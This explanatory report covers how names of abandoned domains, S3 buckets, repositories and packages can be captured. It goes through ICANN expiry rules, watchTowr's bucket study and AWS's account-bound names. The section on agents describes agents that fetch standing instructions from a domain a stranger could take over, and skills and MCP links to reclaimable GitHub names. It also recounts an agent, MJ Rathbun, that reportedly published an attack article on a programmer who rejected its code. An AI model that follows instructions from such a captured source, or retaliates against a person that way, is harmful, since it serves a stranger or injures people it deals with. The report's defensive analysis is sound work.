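# When abandoned domain, storage, repository and package names can be claimed by someone else

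## What happens to a name when its owner disappears

Software finds other software by name. A browser looks up a domain such as example.com, an installer asks a registry for a package, and a script fetches a file from a storage bucket, which is a container for files on a cloud provider's servers. The name, or identifier, is a string of characters that a directory links to a machine or file. The directory is the domain name system (DNS) for domains, the cloud provider's records for buckets, and GitHub's database for code repositories. Whoever runs the directory decides who may hold a name and what happens to it when the holder stops paying, deletes it or dies.

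An abandoned name does little harm unless something still uses it, which is often the case. The name may remain in a program's code, a configuration file, another DNS record or an AI agent's instructions, and each of these places is a reference. Release is the moment when someone other than the former owner can register the name. Capture happens when a stranger then registers it. The references stay the same, so the stranger receives the requests meant for the former owner.

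### Why software trusts the next holder

Suppose a program checks updates.example.com every night for a new version of itself. It looks up the domain's numeric address in the DNS, connects to that address and downloads whatever is there. It never checks who owns the domain. Encryption does not help, because a certificate authority issues the usual kind of web certificate to anyone who demonstrates control of the domain, including a new owner. The program could detect the change of owner only if it checked the download against something the new owner does not get with the domain, such as a signature made with the first owner's private key.

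In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) use the term "ownership epoch" for a period in which one party continuously controls a domain. Maven Central, a public repository of Java software, lets a publisher use the namespace com.example after checking once that the publisher controls example.com. The paper found that 4,842 (15.2%) of Maven Central's 31,853 domain-based namespaces relied on an ownership epoch that had ended. In the Ethereum Name Service, which ties readable names to cryptocurrency wallets, the same was true of 23.8% of the domain links that the service checks once and writes to the blockchain. The service's newer method repeats the check at every use, so its links cannot become stale.

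In 214 of the Maven namespaces, someone published packages after the domain was re-registered. Some of these packages may come from the original publisher, because Maven Central does not withdraw the first publisher's access when the domain lapses, so the figure is not a count of attacks. A build tool that downloads the latest version cannot distinguish the original publisher's packages from those of a new domain owner.

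### Three ways to abandon a name

A domain usually lapses because nobody paid to renew it. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that the domains behind Maven and Ethereum names that disappeared mostly did so just after a whole number of years since registration, as missed annual renewals would produce. Only about 1% of the stale Maven links came from domains that disappeared within their first year. A name can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it, for example because a card expires or the person who used to pay the invoice has left.

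An owner who deliberately deletes or renames a resource tends to forget the references to it. *How to combat bucket squatting in five steps* (Amir and Mulugeta, 2025) describes cloud customers who delete a bucket but leave its name in their documentation and sample code, where an attacker can read it. Researchers at the security firm watchTowr took control of roughly 150 abandoned buckets and in two months received more than 8 million requests for files, including software updates. Some of the requests came from banks and military networks. The problem is harder to spot after a renaming because links keep working at first. GitHub redirects links from a renamed account to the new one, but anyone can then register the old account name and recreate the repository at its old address.

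An owner can also simply stop using an account. On a free service, the account can keep its names for a decade, because there is no fee to miss and nobody deletes it. Nobody else can register those names, but someone may be able to take over the account through another name that has lapsed. If the account's contact address is at an expired domain, whoever registers that domain receives the mail, including password resets. *The Abandoned Side of the Internet* (2014) examined this weakness in the European database of internet address holders. It found 214 expired domains that gave control of 773 blocks of 256 addresses each, along with 54 autonomous systems (networks that manage their own routing). About 90% of these resources were still in use.

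### The timeline

Four dates matter for any abandoned name. Suppose a developer who runs an update server dies on 10 January 2027. The domain comes up for renewal on 1 March and nobody pays. The registration then goes through the usual stages for a domain such as a .com, which take about 80 days in total according to Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, so anyone may register the name from 20 May. The last program that still contacts the server goes out of service on 1 December.

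```
last control     lapse           release           last reference ends
10 Jan 2027      1 Mar 2027      20 May 2027       1 Dec 2027
     |---------------|---------------|------------------|
                      recovery period   capture window
                          80 days          195 days
```

The recovery period runs from lapse or deletion to release, and during it the former owner can still get the name back. The capture window runs from release until nothing refers to the name any more. It measures how long someone else could receive requests for the name, even if nobody ever claims it. For example, a stranger who registers the domain on 4 June receives 180 days of requests.

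Much the same happened in a real case involving the company behind the .mobi domain ending. It once ran its WHOIS server, which shows who has registered a domain, at whois.dotmobiregistry.net, but later moved the service to another address. Murphy (2024) reports in *Hackers break .mobi after Whois domain expires* that the old domain expired in December 2023. On the usual schedule it would have become free in February or March 2024. It then seems to have stayed unclaimed until late August, when, CyberInsider reports, researchers at watchTowr noticed it and bought it. In less than a week their server received 2.5 million queries from 135,000 systems that were still using the old address several years after the service had moved.

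watchTowr's purpose was research, but the position it held was a strong one. ICANN (2025), the body that coordinates the domain name system, warned in a notice about such rogue servers that their operators could run malicious code on vulnerable WHOIS clients, or give false answers about who had registered a domain.

### Five kinds of rule

Organisations that issue names can limit the capture of abandoned names with grace periods or reservations. A grace period is a fixed time after expiry or deletion when only the former owner can recover the name. ICANN's rules for expired domains include one. A reservation temporarily prevents anyone outside the former owner's organisation from reusing a deleted name. For example, GitHub reserves the name of a deleted account for 90 days.

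Retirement permanently bars reuse of a name. GitHub, which also calls this tombstoning, retires certain repository names once their downloads pass a threshold. An owner-bound name includes a part derived from the owner's account, so no other account can ever create it. Amazon's storage service S3 offers bucket names of this type. A discretionary transfer has no fixed timetable. When someone requests another owner's name, the registry's staff judge the request against written criteria and either reassign the name or refuse.

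The developer's server makes the differences easy to compare. The lengths of the grace period and the reservation here are only for illustration.

| Rule | Release | Capture window if the last reference ends on 1 December 2027 | Capture window if the reference never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 March 2027 | 275 days | Unlimited |
| Grace period of 80 days | 20 May 2027 | 195 days | Unlimited |
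| Reservation of 180 days | 28 August 2027 | 95 days | Unlimited |
| Retirement | Never | Zero | Zero |
| Owner-bound name | Never | Zero | Zero |
| Discretionary transfer | When staff approve a request | Depends on the decision | Unlimited after approval |

If a name lapses at time L, the rule delays its release by d days, and the last reference to it ends at time R, the capture window is R − (L + d), or zero if that is negative. Each extra day of delay opens the window one day later. In this example, a delay of 275 days would close the window entirely, but the registry cannot know R, and references in unmaintained software may never end. In that case, the window would still be unlimited after an 80-day delay. Retirement and owner-bound names work differently because they prevent the name from being released at all.

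A request to a retired name fails, and the program that made it may fail too, but that is still better than a successful download from a stranger. Retirement also prevents an honest successor from continuing the project under its old name.

Owner-bound names are only as safe as the account they derive from, because an intruder who takes over a dormant account also gets its names. Names derived from a domain look similar but are weaker. Amir and Mulugeta recommend them for important buckets because Google Cloud lets only a verified owner of the domain, or someone that owner has delegated, create a bucket with the domain in its name. This keeps squatters out as long as the company keeps renewing its domain. If the domain lapses, its next registrant could pass the same verification, just as the next registrant of example.com can claim com.example at Maven Central.

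### Agents that outlast their operators

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and uses tools to carry it out, for example by running code, sending messages or calling other services. Many agents run on a schedule, without a human starting them. An agent is abandoned when it keeps running but nobody supervises it or is responsible for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that an owner dies while the agent keeps running, leaving injured parties with no human to hold responsible.

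Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, add lost keys and organisations that dissolve through apathy. They note that current proposals for governing agents presume a principal who "persists, watches, and can be found". Their paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, but it starts from an existing system. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and issue tokens to pay for their computing. An agent funded this way keeps running after its operator's credit card stops working, but the domain it depends on may well have been paid for with that card and could lapse.

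Well-documented agents with no operator at all are hard to find, but one called MJ Rathbun came close. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes it from the perspective of the programmer it attacked. The agent had its own accounts, a GitHub presence and a blog, and it used scheduled tasks to find open-source projects, submit code and answer comments. After the programmer rejected one of its contributions, it published an article denouncing him. The operator, who later came forward anonymously, described the supervision as "five to ten word replies" and left the agent running for six days after the article appeared. Nobody can verify this description, and the programmer put the odds that the agent had acted on its own at 75%. If the description is accurate, the scheduled tasks would have continued without the operator for as long as the machine and model accounts had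 credit.

The PlugX worm is an older and better example of abandoned software, and it involves no AI. It spreads through USB drives and contacts a fixed IP address for commands. SecurityWeek reports that it spread so widely that its operators apparently gave up the server. In September 2023 the security firm Sekoia acquired the address for $7, according to Security Affairs, and found that 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses were still contacting it every day, almost four years after the worm's launch. Over six months, Sekoia received traffic from about 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries. The number of infected machines is uncertain because the worm gives its victims no unique identifier and one machine can appear under several addresses.

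Agents can depend on a name even more directly, by taking their instructions from it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent running permanently on a user's machine. To join, an agent added a standing order to fetch a file from moltbook.com every 30 minutes and follow it. When Moltbook's staff rewrote the file around 1 March 2026, the number of daily posts fell by half. Control over the agents was not total, since gentle advice in the files had little effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. But the standing order specifies only an address, so it does not depend on who owns the domain. Meta was openly buying the site in March 2026, as reported in Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now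 it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), but the order would work the same way for someone who picked up the domain after a lapse.

A typical agent relies on several kinds of names. It may read instructions from a domain, keep its files in a storage bucket, pull code from a repository, install packages from a registry and load a model from a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Its tools also have names. These tools include "skills" (files of instructions for a particular task) and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

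Some skills and MCP servers already point to names that someone else could claim. *Context Matters* (2026) found 121 skills that pointed to seven GitHub repositories open to takeover, and it tested only repositories with five or more stars. For MCP servers, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) checked 1,379 dead links and found 212 that pointed to GitHub accounts anyone could register again. In another 304 cases, the owners had renamed their accounts, so the links still worked and gave no sign of trouble.

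The number of abandoned agents is unknown. On Moltbook, 92.7% of the 53,809 agents that had acted at least five times had stopped by the end of a 40-day study, though they may still have been active elsewhere. Inside companies, idle agents seem to be more common. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports figures from the security vendor Arrakis, which examined thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and they kept their credentials. Some agents run only once a quarter, so the 44% that had been idle for 180 days is a safer estimate of how many are out of use. Roughly a quarter of the dormant agents would start on an unsigned request from outside the organisation. The vendor's chief executive said that in most companies nobody owns an agent that has fallen out of use.

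Registrars send expiry notices and hold the name for a grace period so that the owner can renew it. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues observe that these safeguards help only owners who intend to keep their domains. An owner who has died or forgotten the agent is in the same position as one who has lost interest, because nobody reads the notices. Unless someone has given the agent the means to pay and access to the mailbox that receives the notices, the recovery period runs out while the agent goes on working, and the name becomes available.

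## Expired domain names under ICANN's rules

The length of a domain's recovery period depends mainly on two businesses, a registry and a registrar. A registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, as Verisign does for .com. A registrar, such as GoDaddy, sells registrations to the public and enters them in the registry's list. The registrant is the person or company that holds the name. Many registrants buy from a reseller, which passes their orders to a registrar.

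ICANN's contracts with the registries and registrars of generic endings such as .com and .org contain two policies on expiry. The Expired Domain Deletion Policy (EDDP) requires registrars to cancel names that nobody renews. The Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP) gives former owners a chance to get their names back.

### From the first notice to release

The developer in the earlier example died on 10 January 2027, and the update server's domain expires on 1 March. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registrar to send notices about a month and about a week before expiry. ICANN accepts 26 to 35 days for the first notice and 4 to 10 days for the second, so the first must go out between 25 January and 3 February, and the second between 19 and 25 February. If the name is neither renewed nor deleted, the registrar must send a third notice, with renewal instructions,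 within five days after expiry, by 6 March. All three must be sent by a method, such as email, that requires no action from the registrant, which rules out messages that can be read only after logging in.

From 1 March the registrar may delete the registration at any time, but it often waits. Konings (2011) explains the mechanism in *Final Report on the Post-Expiration Domain Name Recovery Policy Development Process*. When a registration expires, the registry automatically extends it by a year and in most cases bills the registrar. The registrar can still delete the name during the next 45 days, called the auto-renew grace period. Meanwhile the public record shows an expiry date of 1 March 2028, although the registrant has paid nothing, which can mislead anyone checking whether the domain is about to lapse.

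If the registrant does not renew, the EDDP requires the registrar to cancel the registration by the end of the auto-renew grace period, unless an exception applies. The exceptions listed in ICANN's summary, *Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP) and Expired Domain Deletion Policy (EDDP)*, include court orders, trademark proceedings, bankruptcy, payment disputes and failures in the registrar's own renewal process, but not the owner's death. ICANN can approve other exceptions, as it did for registrants in areas affected by Hurricane Maria.

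Under one exception that protects people other than the owner, a registrar may keep an expired domain registered if the domain hosts name servers (the machines that answer DNS queries) for third parties, whose own domains could otherwise stop working. The rules have no such exception for a domain from which other people's software downloads updates.

Before deleting an expired domain, the registrar must stop it from working by interrupting the DNS path to the former owner's server for at least the last eight days in which the owner can renew. If the registrar deletes the name within eight days of expiry, the interruption runs from expiry to deletion. In ICANN's example, a name expires on 1 October and is deleted on 20 October, so the interruption has to cover 12 to 20 October. Konings reports that the working group behind the policy saw the interruption as one of the more effective ways to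 get a registrant's attention.

Deletion starts the 30-day Redemption Grace Period. During this period, the registry turns off DNS for the name and refuses transfers to other registrars, except for certain bulk transfers. The former owner can still restore the name, but only through the registrar that deleted it. DNSimple's *Domain Expiration Reference*, a help page from a domain reseller, describes the cost as a restore fee plus the renewal fee. The name then enters "pending delete" for five days, during which nobody can recover it. After that, anyone may register it.

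The outcome depends heavily on when the registrar deletes the name:

| Stage | Deletion after 45 days | Deletion on the day of expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 1 March | 1 March |
| Latest start of the DNS outage | 7 April | 1 March |
| Deletion, start of redemption | 15 April | 1 March |
| End of redemption | 15 May | 31 March |
| Release (approximate) | 20 May | 5 April |
| Days from expiry to release | 80 | 35 |
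| Capture window if the last reference ends on 1 December | 195 days | 240 days |

Both schedules comply with the policy. A registrar that deletes a name on the day it expires does not have to send the post-expiry notice, which is required only if the registrar still has the registration. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) records that registrars can set the auto-renew period anywhere from 0 to 45 days. DNSimple tells customers that they may get a 29-day grace period for most generic domains, but it does not guarantee any, and it offers none for some names that renew only automatically. The 80-day schedule is therefore common but not guaranteed. After a registrar deletes a name, the owner can rely on having 30 days to redeem it, and everyone else can rely on about 35 days before a stranger can register it.

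### Notices that go astray

Registrars often get the notices wrong. The ICANN Business Constituency (2025), which represents companies that use domains, reports that more than half of the compliance cases in ICANN's data for 2020 to early 2025 involved missed reminders. It attributes these to oversights by resellers or by privacy services that stand in for the registrant.

Hedlund (2022), in *ICANN Contractual Compliance Enforcement of the ERRP & EDDP*, describes how registrants can lose names they registered through resellers. Some resellers enter their own contact details in the registration record, receive the reminders and never forward them. Some registrars believe that notifying the reseller is enough. In other cases, customers pay the reseller for a renewal that never reaches the registrar. The registrar remains responsible in all these cases, but the name may already be lost by the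 time a registrant complains to ICANN.

Notices can also fail because of the contact details a registrant has chosen. If the contact address is at the expiring domain, the DNS interruption cuts off the mailbox to which the registrar sends its last warning. ICANN recommends a second address at another domain but does not require one. Sending more emails does not help if the recipient cannot read them. The hosting company Hosting Dude's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP) Compliance Statement* promises five emails before expiry instead of the required two, but they all go to the domain's administrative contact, who may be the developer who died.

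### Sales before deletion

The redemption period begins when a registrar deletes a name, but many registrars sell expired names before deleting them. According to Hedlund, the registrar auctions the name during the auto-renew grace period and assigns it to the highest bidder. The name stays at the same registrar and never enters redemption. ICANN's policies do not prohibit this, because they require a redemption period only for names that a registrar deletes. Some registrants who lost names this way complained to ICANN that they had not received the 30-day redemption period.

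In *How is GoDaddy able to have a Redemption Grace Period (RGP)*, a thread on the domain traders' forum NamePros, the user ohp quotes GoDaddy's policy that an expired domain goes to auction on day 26. The owner can still renew at the normal price then, but not once there is an active bid. If the developer's domain were at GoDaddy on these terms, the auction would open on 27 March. A bid that day, 54 days before the release date of 20 May, would prevent the developer's heirs from renewing the domain.

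The poster thought that GoDaddy was breaking ICANN's 30-day rule. Another user replied that day 26 falls before redemption, and that a name enters redemption only if nobody buys it. A third user concluded that the policy protects only names so worthless that nobody will bid for them. That slightly overstates the problem, since a registrar may choose to be more generous and not every registrar runs auctions, but the policy does give less protection to names that people want to buy. Traffic helps make an expired domain worth buying, so a name that thousands of programs still contact is more likely than most to find a bidder before it reaches redemption.

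ABTdomain's *Expired Domains*, a commercial tracker, counted 68,130 expired .com, .net and .org names whose auctions ended on 7 April 2026, and 102,752 names under those endings that entered deletion the same day. The auction figure includes unsold names and covers only the domains the company monitors, so it does not give the share of expired names that skip redemption.

Registrars can also keep expired names for themselves by renewing them on their own account and holding them for resale, which the Business Constituency calls warehousing. The arbitration centre of the World Intellectual Property Organization told ICANN in 2025 that names rarely seem to reach expiration or deletion, but it gave no count. It also pointed to court cases over registrars that took control of names early. ICANN's review had concentrated on compliance data, and lawyers for trademark owners objected that this overlooked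 names that never reached deletion.

### Does a sale require an outage?

Suppose the developer's registrar sells the domain in late March. It is unclear whether the registrar must first interrupt the DNS for eight days, because the policy sets the timing of the interruption by when the registrar "deletes" the registration and never defines that word. Hedlund says it could mean sending a command to the registry or removing the name from the customer's account, as the registrar does in a sale. If removal from the account counts, the interruption applies to sales too. Otherwise, the new holder can point the domain at another server before the old holder has seen it fail.

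The same ambiguity weakens the right to renew. Registrars must let the former owner renew the name from expiry until the interruption period ends. If a sale requires no interruption, that rule doesn't set how long the right lasts.

The policy's history supports the broader reading. According to Konings, the working group recommended that every expired name stop working for at least eight consecutive days at some point after expiry, and that the owner be able to renew until those days were over. The recommendation allowed for early deletion but did not make deletion a condition. Another recommendation barred registrars from refusing a renewal because of changes they had themselves made to the registration record. A sale that ends the right to renew on day 26, with no outage, is hard to reconcile with either recommendation.

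However, the final policy, which binds registrars, sets out the interruption only for registrations that the registrar deletes. ICANN's enforcement department leans towards the narrow reading. Hedlund presents both meanings of "delete" but then writes that the interruption period "is not required in cases where the domain name is not deleted". A registrar that sells a working domain without an outage therefore probably faces no penalty. Some registrars switch names off anyway. DNSimple's domains stop working as soon as they expire, and Konings found in 2011 that most expired domains led to a replacement page at some point. But an owner, or anyone whose software depends on the name, cannot count on an interruption.

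### Endings with other rules

A sponsored ending, such as .aero for the air-transport industry, serves a particular community represented by a sponsor. The policy exempts the registries of these endings from offering the 30-day redemption period, so some may not have one. ICANN dropped the distinction for the many endings it has added since 2012, which must offer redemption. The DNS interruption also applies only as far as the registry permits. The working group gave .tel as a case where a registrar might not be able to interrupt the DNS.

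Two-letter endings belong to countries and territories, whose registries generally set their own terms. Software companies often use .io, and AI companies often use .ai, which belongs to Anguilla. DNSimple warns that .uk, .io and .sh may have grace and redemption periods of a different length, or none, and that under some endings the registry deletes a name as soon as it expires. If that happened to the developer's name, a stranger could take it on 1 March and the capture window would be 275 days, the same as with no rule at all.

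ICANN can do little for people who lose country-code domains. Between October 2016 and August 2020, it received 3,563 complaints about renewals and closed 3,088 as invalid or outside its remit, including some about country-code domains. Anyone who relies on such a domain needs to read both the registry's and the registrar's terms.

### Two decades of policy

The EDDP took effect in December 2004. In November 2008 ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee, which speaks for ordinary internet users, asked for a study of whether owners could recover names after expiry. The working group that followed ran from July 2009 to June 2011 and made 18 recommendations, all by full consensus. Some members had asked for research on how often people lose domains by accident, but nobody presented any figures.

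ICANN's board approved the recommendations in October 2011, and the ERRP came into force on 31 August 2013. Most generic registries already offered a redemption period by then, but registrars did not have to pass it on to their customers. The ERRP required registries to offer the period and registrars to pass it on.

ICANN published a revised text of the policy in February 2024 to fit new rules on registration data, and registries and registrars had to adopt it by 21 August 2025. The eight days of interruption, the 30 days of redemption and the dates for notices are the same as those Tubergen (2015) explained to registrars in *Expired Names Webinar*.

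The GNSO Council, which makes ICANN's policy for generic domains, considered requesting a review of the substance of the expiration policies in 2020 but put it off for two years because of its workload, according to DiBiase's *Motion to Defer Request for Policy Status Report on Expiration Policies*. It requested the review in June 2024, and ICANN published a draft for comment in May 2025. The At-Large committee's response went furthest of the ten received. It asked for one enforceable policy in place of two, clear definitions of words such as "delete", and obligations that bind resellers as well as registrars.

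ICANN's Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group proposed a 60-day redemption period for non-commercial owners and a 90-day bar on re-registration for high-priority names, such as .org domains and those of humanitarian organisations. If the bar started when a name would otherwise become free, it would move the developer's release date from 20 May to 18 August and cut the capture window from 195 days to 105. It would not prevent a sale in March unless it also covered names that registrars sell before deletion.

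The registrars and registries saw no urgent need for change and pointed to the number of complaints, which is fairly low. Hedlund reports 36,409 complaints of all kinds between September 2020 and August 2022, about 6% of which involved renewals. But complaints are a poor measure of what happens to abandoned names, because owners who have died cannot complain and people whose software still contacts the domain usually do not know that it has lapsed. Audits can find failures that nobody has reported, and 21 of the 58 registrars examined in ICANN's 2017–18 audit round fell short of the ERRP.

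Grundmann (2025), in *PSR on Expiration Policies*, sent the finished review to the GNSO Council ahead of a presentation on 26 October 2025. After the council's meeting on 13 November, Payne, in *Expiration Policies*, told members that they were to ask their own groups whether any further work was needed. If a group said yes, the subject would join the discussion of the council's priorities. The minutes of the meeting (GNSO Council, 2025) show that the council did not go straight to making new rules or forming a small group to study the review.

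### What the outage does to software

The interruption is meant to alert the owner, but it also affects every program that uses the name. Konings defines it as a complete loss of internet service except for one informational web page, at a single address where only port 80 is open. Port 80 carries unencrypted web traffic, so a program that requires an encrypted connection gets no response. One that accepts an unencrypted connection may receive the registrar's page, which must state that the domain has expired and explain how to renew it. An updater expecting a software package could not use this page, but an AI agent could read and perhaps understand it. The page is therefore the only warning in the policy that can reach users of the name as well as its owner.

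During the redemption period, the registry removes the domain from the file it publishes to the DNS, so all lookups and email fail. If the developer's registrar does no more than the policy requires and deletes the name on 15 April, the update server is unreachable from 7 April until at least 20 May, or 43 days. If a stranger registers the domain on 4 June, as in the earlier example, and sets up a server the same day, the outage lasts 58 days. That night, the update check finds the new server's address, accepts the new owner's valid certificate, and starts the download.

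Few programs would flag this recovery as suspicious. A failed lookup is nearly always a temporary fault, so programs usually try again later, and an ordinary updater has no need to record that the name was missing for two months. A change of owner therefore looks the same as the end of a long network problem.

The outage can still help, because it breaks systems that depend on the name while nobody can yet exploit it, and a person who investigates the failure may remove the reference before release. This shortens the capture window, since the waiting period delays the release and the failures bring forward the date of the last reference. It works only if someone notices the failures. The old .mobi WHOIS domain must have been out of service for months before researchers bought it, and many systems were still contacting it.

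A sale before deletion can remove even this signal. If the registrar never interrupts the DNS, the domain may point to the developer's server one night and the buyer's the next, with no failed check in between. The registration also keeps its original creation date because the registry never deleted it, whereas a name registered after release gets a new one. A service that watches for deletions or new creation dates would detect the stranger who registers the name on 4 June but miss the bidder who buys it in March. This matters to any software registry that relies on domains to identify people, such as PyPI, which checks for expired email domains, and the MCP Registry, where publishers can use server names derived from their domains.

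## Deleted bucket names at Amazon S3

Amazon S3 storage buckets have no equivalent of the 30-day period in which the former owner of a deleted .com domain can redeem it. S3 is part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and by default customers choose bucket names from one shared pool, the global namespace. Under AWS's *General purpose bucket naming rules*, a name must be unique within a partition, which is a group of AWS regions. The four partitions are the standard regions, China, the US government cloud and the European Sovereign Cloud. Once the owner deletes a bucket, any account in the same partition can create a new one with the same name and receive the requests meant for the old one.

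A deleted bucket's name may take a little while to become free, because the deletion has to spread through S3's systems. AWS says customers can often recreate a bucket within a few hours, but that it may take 48 to 72 hours. The former owner has no priority when this delay ends.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example kept the update files in a bucket, and a relative deleted the bucket on 1 March 2027 while tidying up the account. A stranger could probably take the name by 4 March. If programs kept requesting files until 1 December, the capture window would be at least 272 days, compared with 195 days for the domain on its usual schedule.

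If owners are worried that someone else will claim a bucket's name, AWS advises them not to delete the bucket. It recommends deleting the files, which account for most of the cost, and keeping the empty bucket with requests blocked. This prevents others from claiming the name, but only while the owner's AWS account stays open.

### What 150 abandoned buckets received

The research behind watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, published in February 2025, began when a researcher clicked a link to a security company's report and got S3's "NoSuchBucket" error, which names the missing bucket. Anyone who sees this error has found a reference still in use and a bucket name that is probably free to claim.

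From November 2024, watchTowr searched for more such references in places like source code, mobile apps, documentation and deployment instructions. It limited the search to material that seemed to come from governments, Fortune 500 companies, technology and security firms, and major open-source projects. When a name looked interesting, the researchers registered it through AWS's ordinary form. For each request, they recorded the file requested and the address it came from, and they sent back nothing harmful. The roughly 150 buckets cost a little over $400, including fees for searching the logs.

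The 8 million requests in two months included requests for software updates, ready-to-run programs, virtual machine images and templates for setting up cloud systems. The harm a malicious owner could have done depended on whether the requesting program checked what it received. Some requests came from the Linux version of an antivirus product, through the package managers apt and yum. Both verify cryptographic signatures, so they would have rejected a stranger's package. Many Mac applications requested a list of updates through a tool called Sparkle. The list is unsigned, but Sparkle installs an update only if the developer of the existing application has signed it. A stranger could still have used the release notes to persuade people to download a fake version manually.

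Other systems had no such protection. Newly started VPN appliances, which control access to a company's internal network, appeared to request their configuration file from one bucket, and whoever supplied that file would have controlled the appliance. Build servers made more than a million requests for files that list a program's components, many of them to a bucket that had once distributed a crash-reporting tool. Machines that seemed to belong to a major payment card processor downloaded an unsigned program for managing virtual machines.

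Some of the references were very old. Copies of the app for Houseparty, a social network that shut down in 2021, were still sending update requests from almost 3,000 addresses. The developers of Emscripten, a tool for compiling programs to run in browsers, removed a bucket from their documentation in March 2015, but requests for its files were still arriving some nine years later. Only Amazon knows when the bucket was deleted, so the name may have been free for less than nine years. Even so, the case shows that correcting documentation does little about copies of the old address already in people's scripts.

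The 8 million figure counts requests, not machines. At least one of the names may never have belonged to the project that referred to it and could have started as a typo. Because watchTowr picked names that looked promising, an average abandoned bucket must receive far less traffic, but an attacker would also pick the promising names. TechTarget's *WatchTowr warns abandoned S3 buckets pose supply chain risk* describes a 2023 case in which the security firm Checkmarx found that someone had taken over a recently abandoned bucket and used it to poison bignum, a package on the JavaScript registry npm.

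### The argument over retiring every name

If watchTowr had deleted its buckets after the study, it would have released the names again while publicising them. Instead, it returned a few buckets to vendors it already knew and transferred the rest to AWS, which blocked anyone from creating buckets with those names again.

Benjamin Harris, watchTowr's chief executive, wanted AWS to go further and bar the reuse of every bucket name ever used. This would stop people from claiming the names of deleted S3 buckets. Harris conceded that it could make the service less convenient, for example for customers who move buckets between accounts. It would also affect customers who want to move a bucket to another region, because they have to delete the bucket before they can reuse its name there. AWS could solve the region problem by letting the former owner's account reuse the name, but moving a bucket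 to another account would still require an exception.

AWS replied that its services were working as expected and that the problem arose when customers deleted buckets that other people's applications still used. It complained that watchTowr had not notified it before doing the research. It recommended putting unique identifiers in bucket names and pointed to the bucket owner condition, a feature launched in 2020 that lets a program check who owns a bucket. It did not address the proposal to retire all used names. In *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*, Harris told the news site The Record that watchTowr would defer to AWS on why AWS had not made that change.

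AWS is right about the cause, but the risk falls mostly on people other than the customers who deleted the buckets. A hospital or bank that installed a supplier's software cannot control whether the supplier keeps a bucket, and may not know that the bucket exists. Unique identifiers do not help these users much. A long random string in a bucket name prevents accidental clashes and guessing, but watchTowr found the names in code and documentation, where a random string is as easy to copy as a simple word.

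### Checking the owner with each request

The owner check is a better solution, at least for some programs. AWS's *Amazon S3 bucket owner condition helps to validate correct bucket ownership* (2020) introduced it as an optional part of a request. The program sends the 12-digit ID of the AWS account it expects to own the bucket. According to AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition*, S3 compares this ID with the actual owner's before doing anything else, and rejects the request with an "Access Denied" error if they differ.

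A download with the check looks like this in AWS's command-line tool:

```
aws s3api get-object --bucket example-updates --key latest.zip \
    --expected-bucket-owner 111122223333 latest.zip
```

If the owner deletes example-updates and a stranger with another account number recreates it, this command fails. Without the --expected-bucket-owner option, it would download the stranger's file. The check also works for uploads, so it can stop a program from sending private data to a stranger. When a program copies a file between two buckets, it can check both owners.

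Checking the bucket owner's account number keeps working indefinitely, because AWS never reuses the number of a permanently closed account. A program that requires the owner to be account 111122223333 will reject any other account that later owns the bucket, even decades after the original account has closed. The capture window for that program is effectively zero, even though the bucket name is free to claim.

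However, someone has to add the check to every program that uses the bucket, and has to know the owner's account number. In AWS's example, a customer called Bea accidentally leaves her live application connected to a test bucket in another of her accounts. She controls both the application and the buckets, so she can easily add the number. Most of the requests in watchTowr's study came instead from browsers, installers and scripts that followed an ordinary web address, and such requests do not normally include an account number. Harris told TechTarget that he did not consider the check relevant to the problem his company had found.

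A supplier could build the check into its software before release, but cannot add it to old copies that no longer receive updates, or to any copy after going out of business. The check is most useful to an AI agent's operator who sets up both the agent and its storage, provided the operator adds it while still around. The check verifies only the owner's account number, so it doesn't protect against an intruder who gets into the right account and changes the files.

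### Bucket names tied to one account

On 12 March 2026 AWS introduced a way to avoid the problem when creating a bucket. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* describes the "account regional namespace", a part of the global namespace reserved for one account. Its owner-bound names follow a fixed format:

```
prefix-accountID-region-an

updates-123456789012-us-east-1-an
```

The customer chooses only the prefix, here "updates". The rest is the customer's account number, the code for the AWS region (us-east-1 is in northern Virginia) and the ending "-an", which AWS reserves for these buckets. The whole name can have at most 63 characters. In us-east-1, the part after the prefix uses 26 of them, which leaves 37 for the prefix.

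To create such a bucket through AWS's API, a customer sends the full name and sets the x-amz-bucket-namespace request header to "account-regional". In the web console, the customer chooses the account regional option and types the prefix, and AWS adds the rest of the name. If another account tries to create a bucket whose name ends with this customer's account number, S3 rejects the request. One Cloud Please's *Bucketsquatting is (Finally) Dead* (2026), by a researcher who had pressed AWS on the issue for about a decade, gives the error as "InvalidBucketNamespace". The owner gets the same error if the region in the name differs from the region where the bucket is being created.

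If the owner deletes the bucket, only the same account can use the name again. This lets the owner correct a mistaken deletion and prevents a stranger from exploiting it. The protection is close to what Harris had asked for, but it covers only buckets created under the new scheme.

The scheme also protects bucket names that a company has not used yet. Many companies name their buckets using a pattern, such as myapp-us-east-1, and a stranger who knows the pattern can register the name for a region that the company has not reached. When the company expands there, its software may use the stranger's bucket. According to One Cloud Please, AWS's own teams often made this mistake. With the account number in the name, a stranger can still guess the company's next bucket name but cannot create the bucket.

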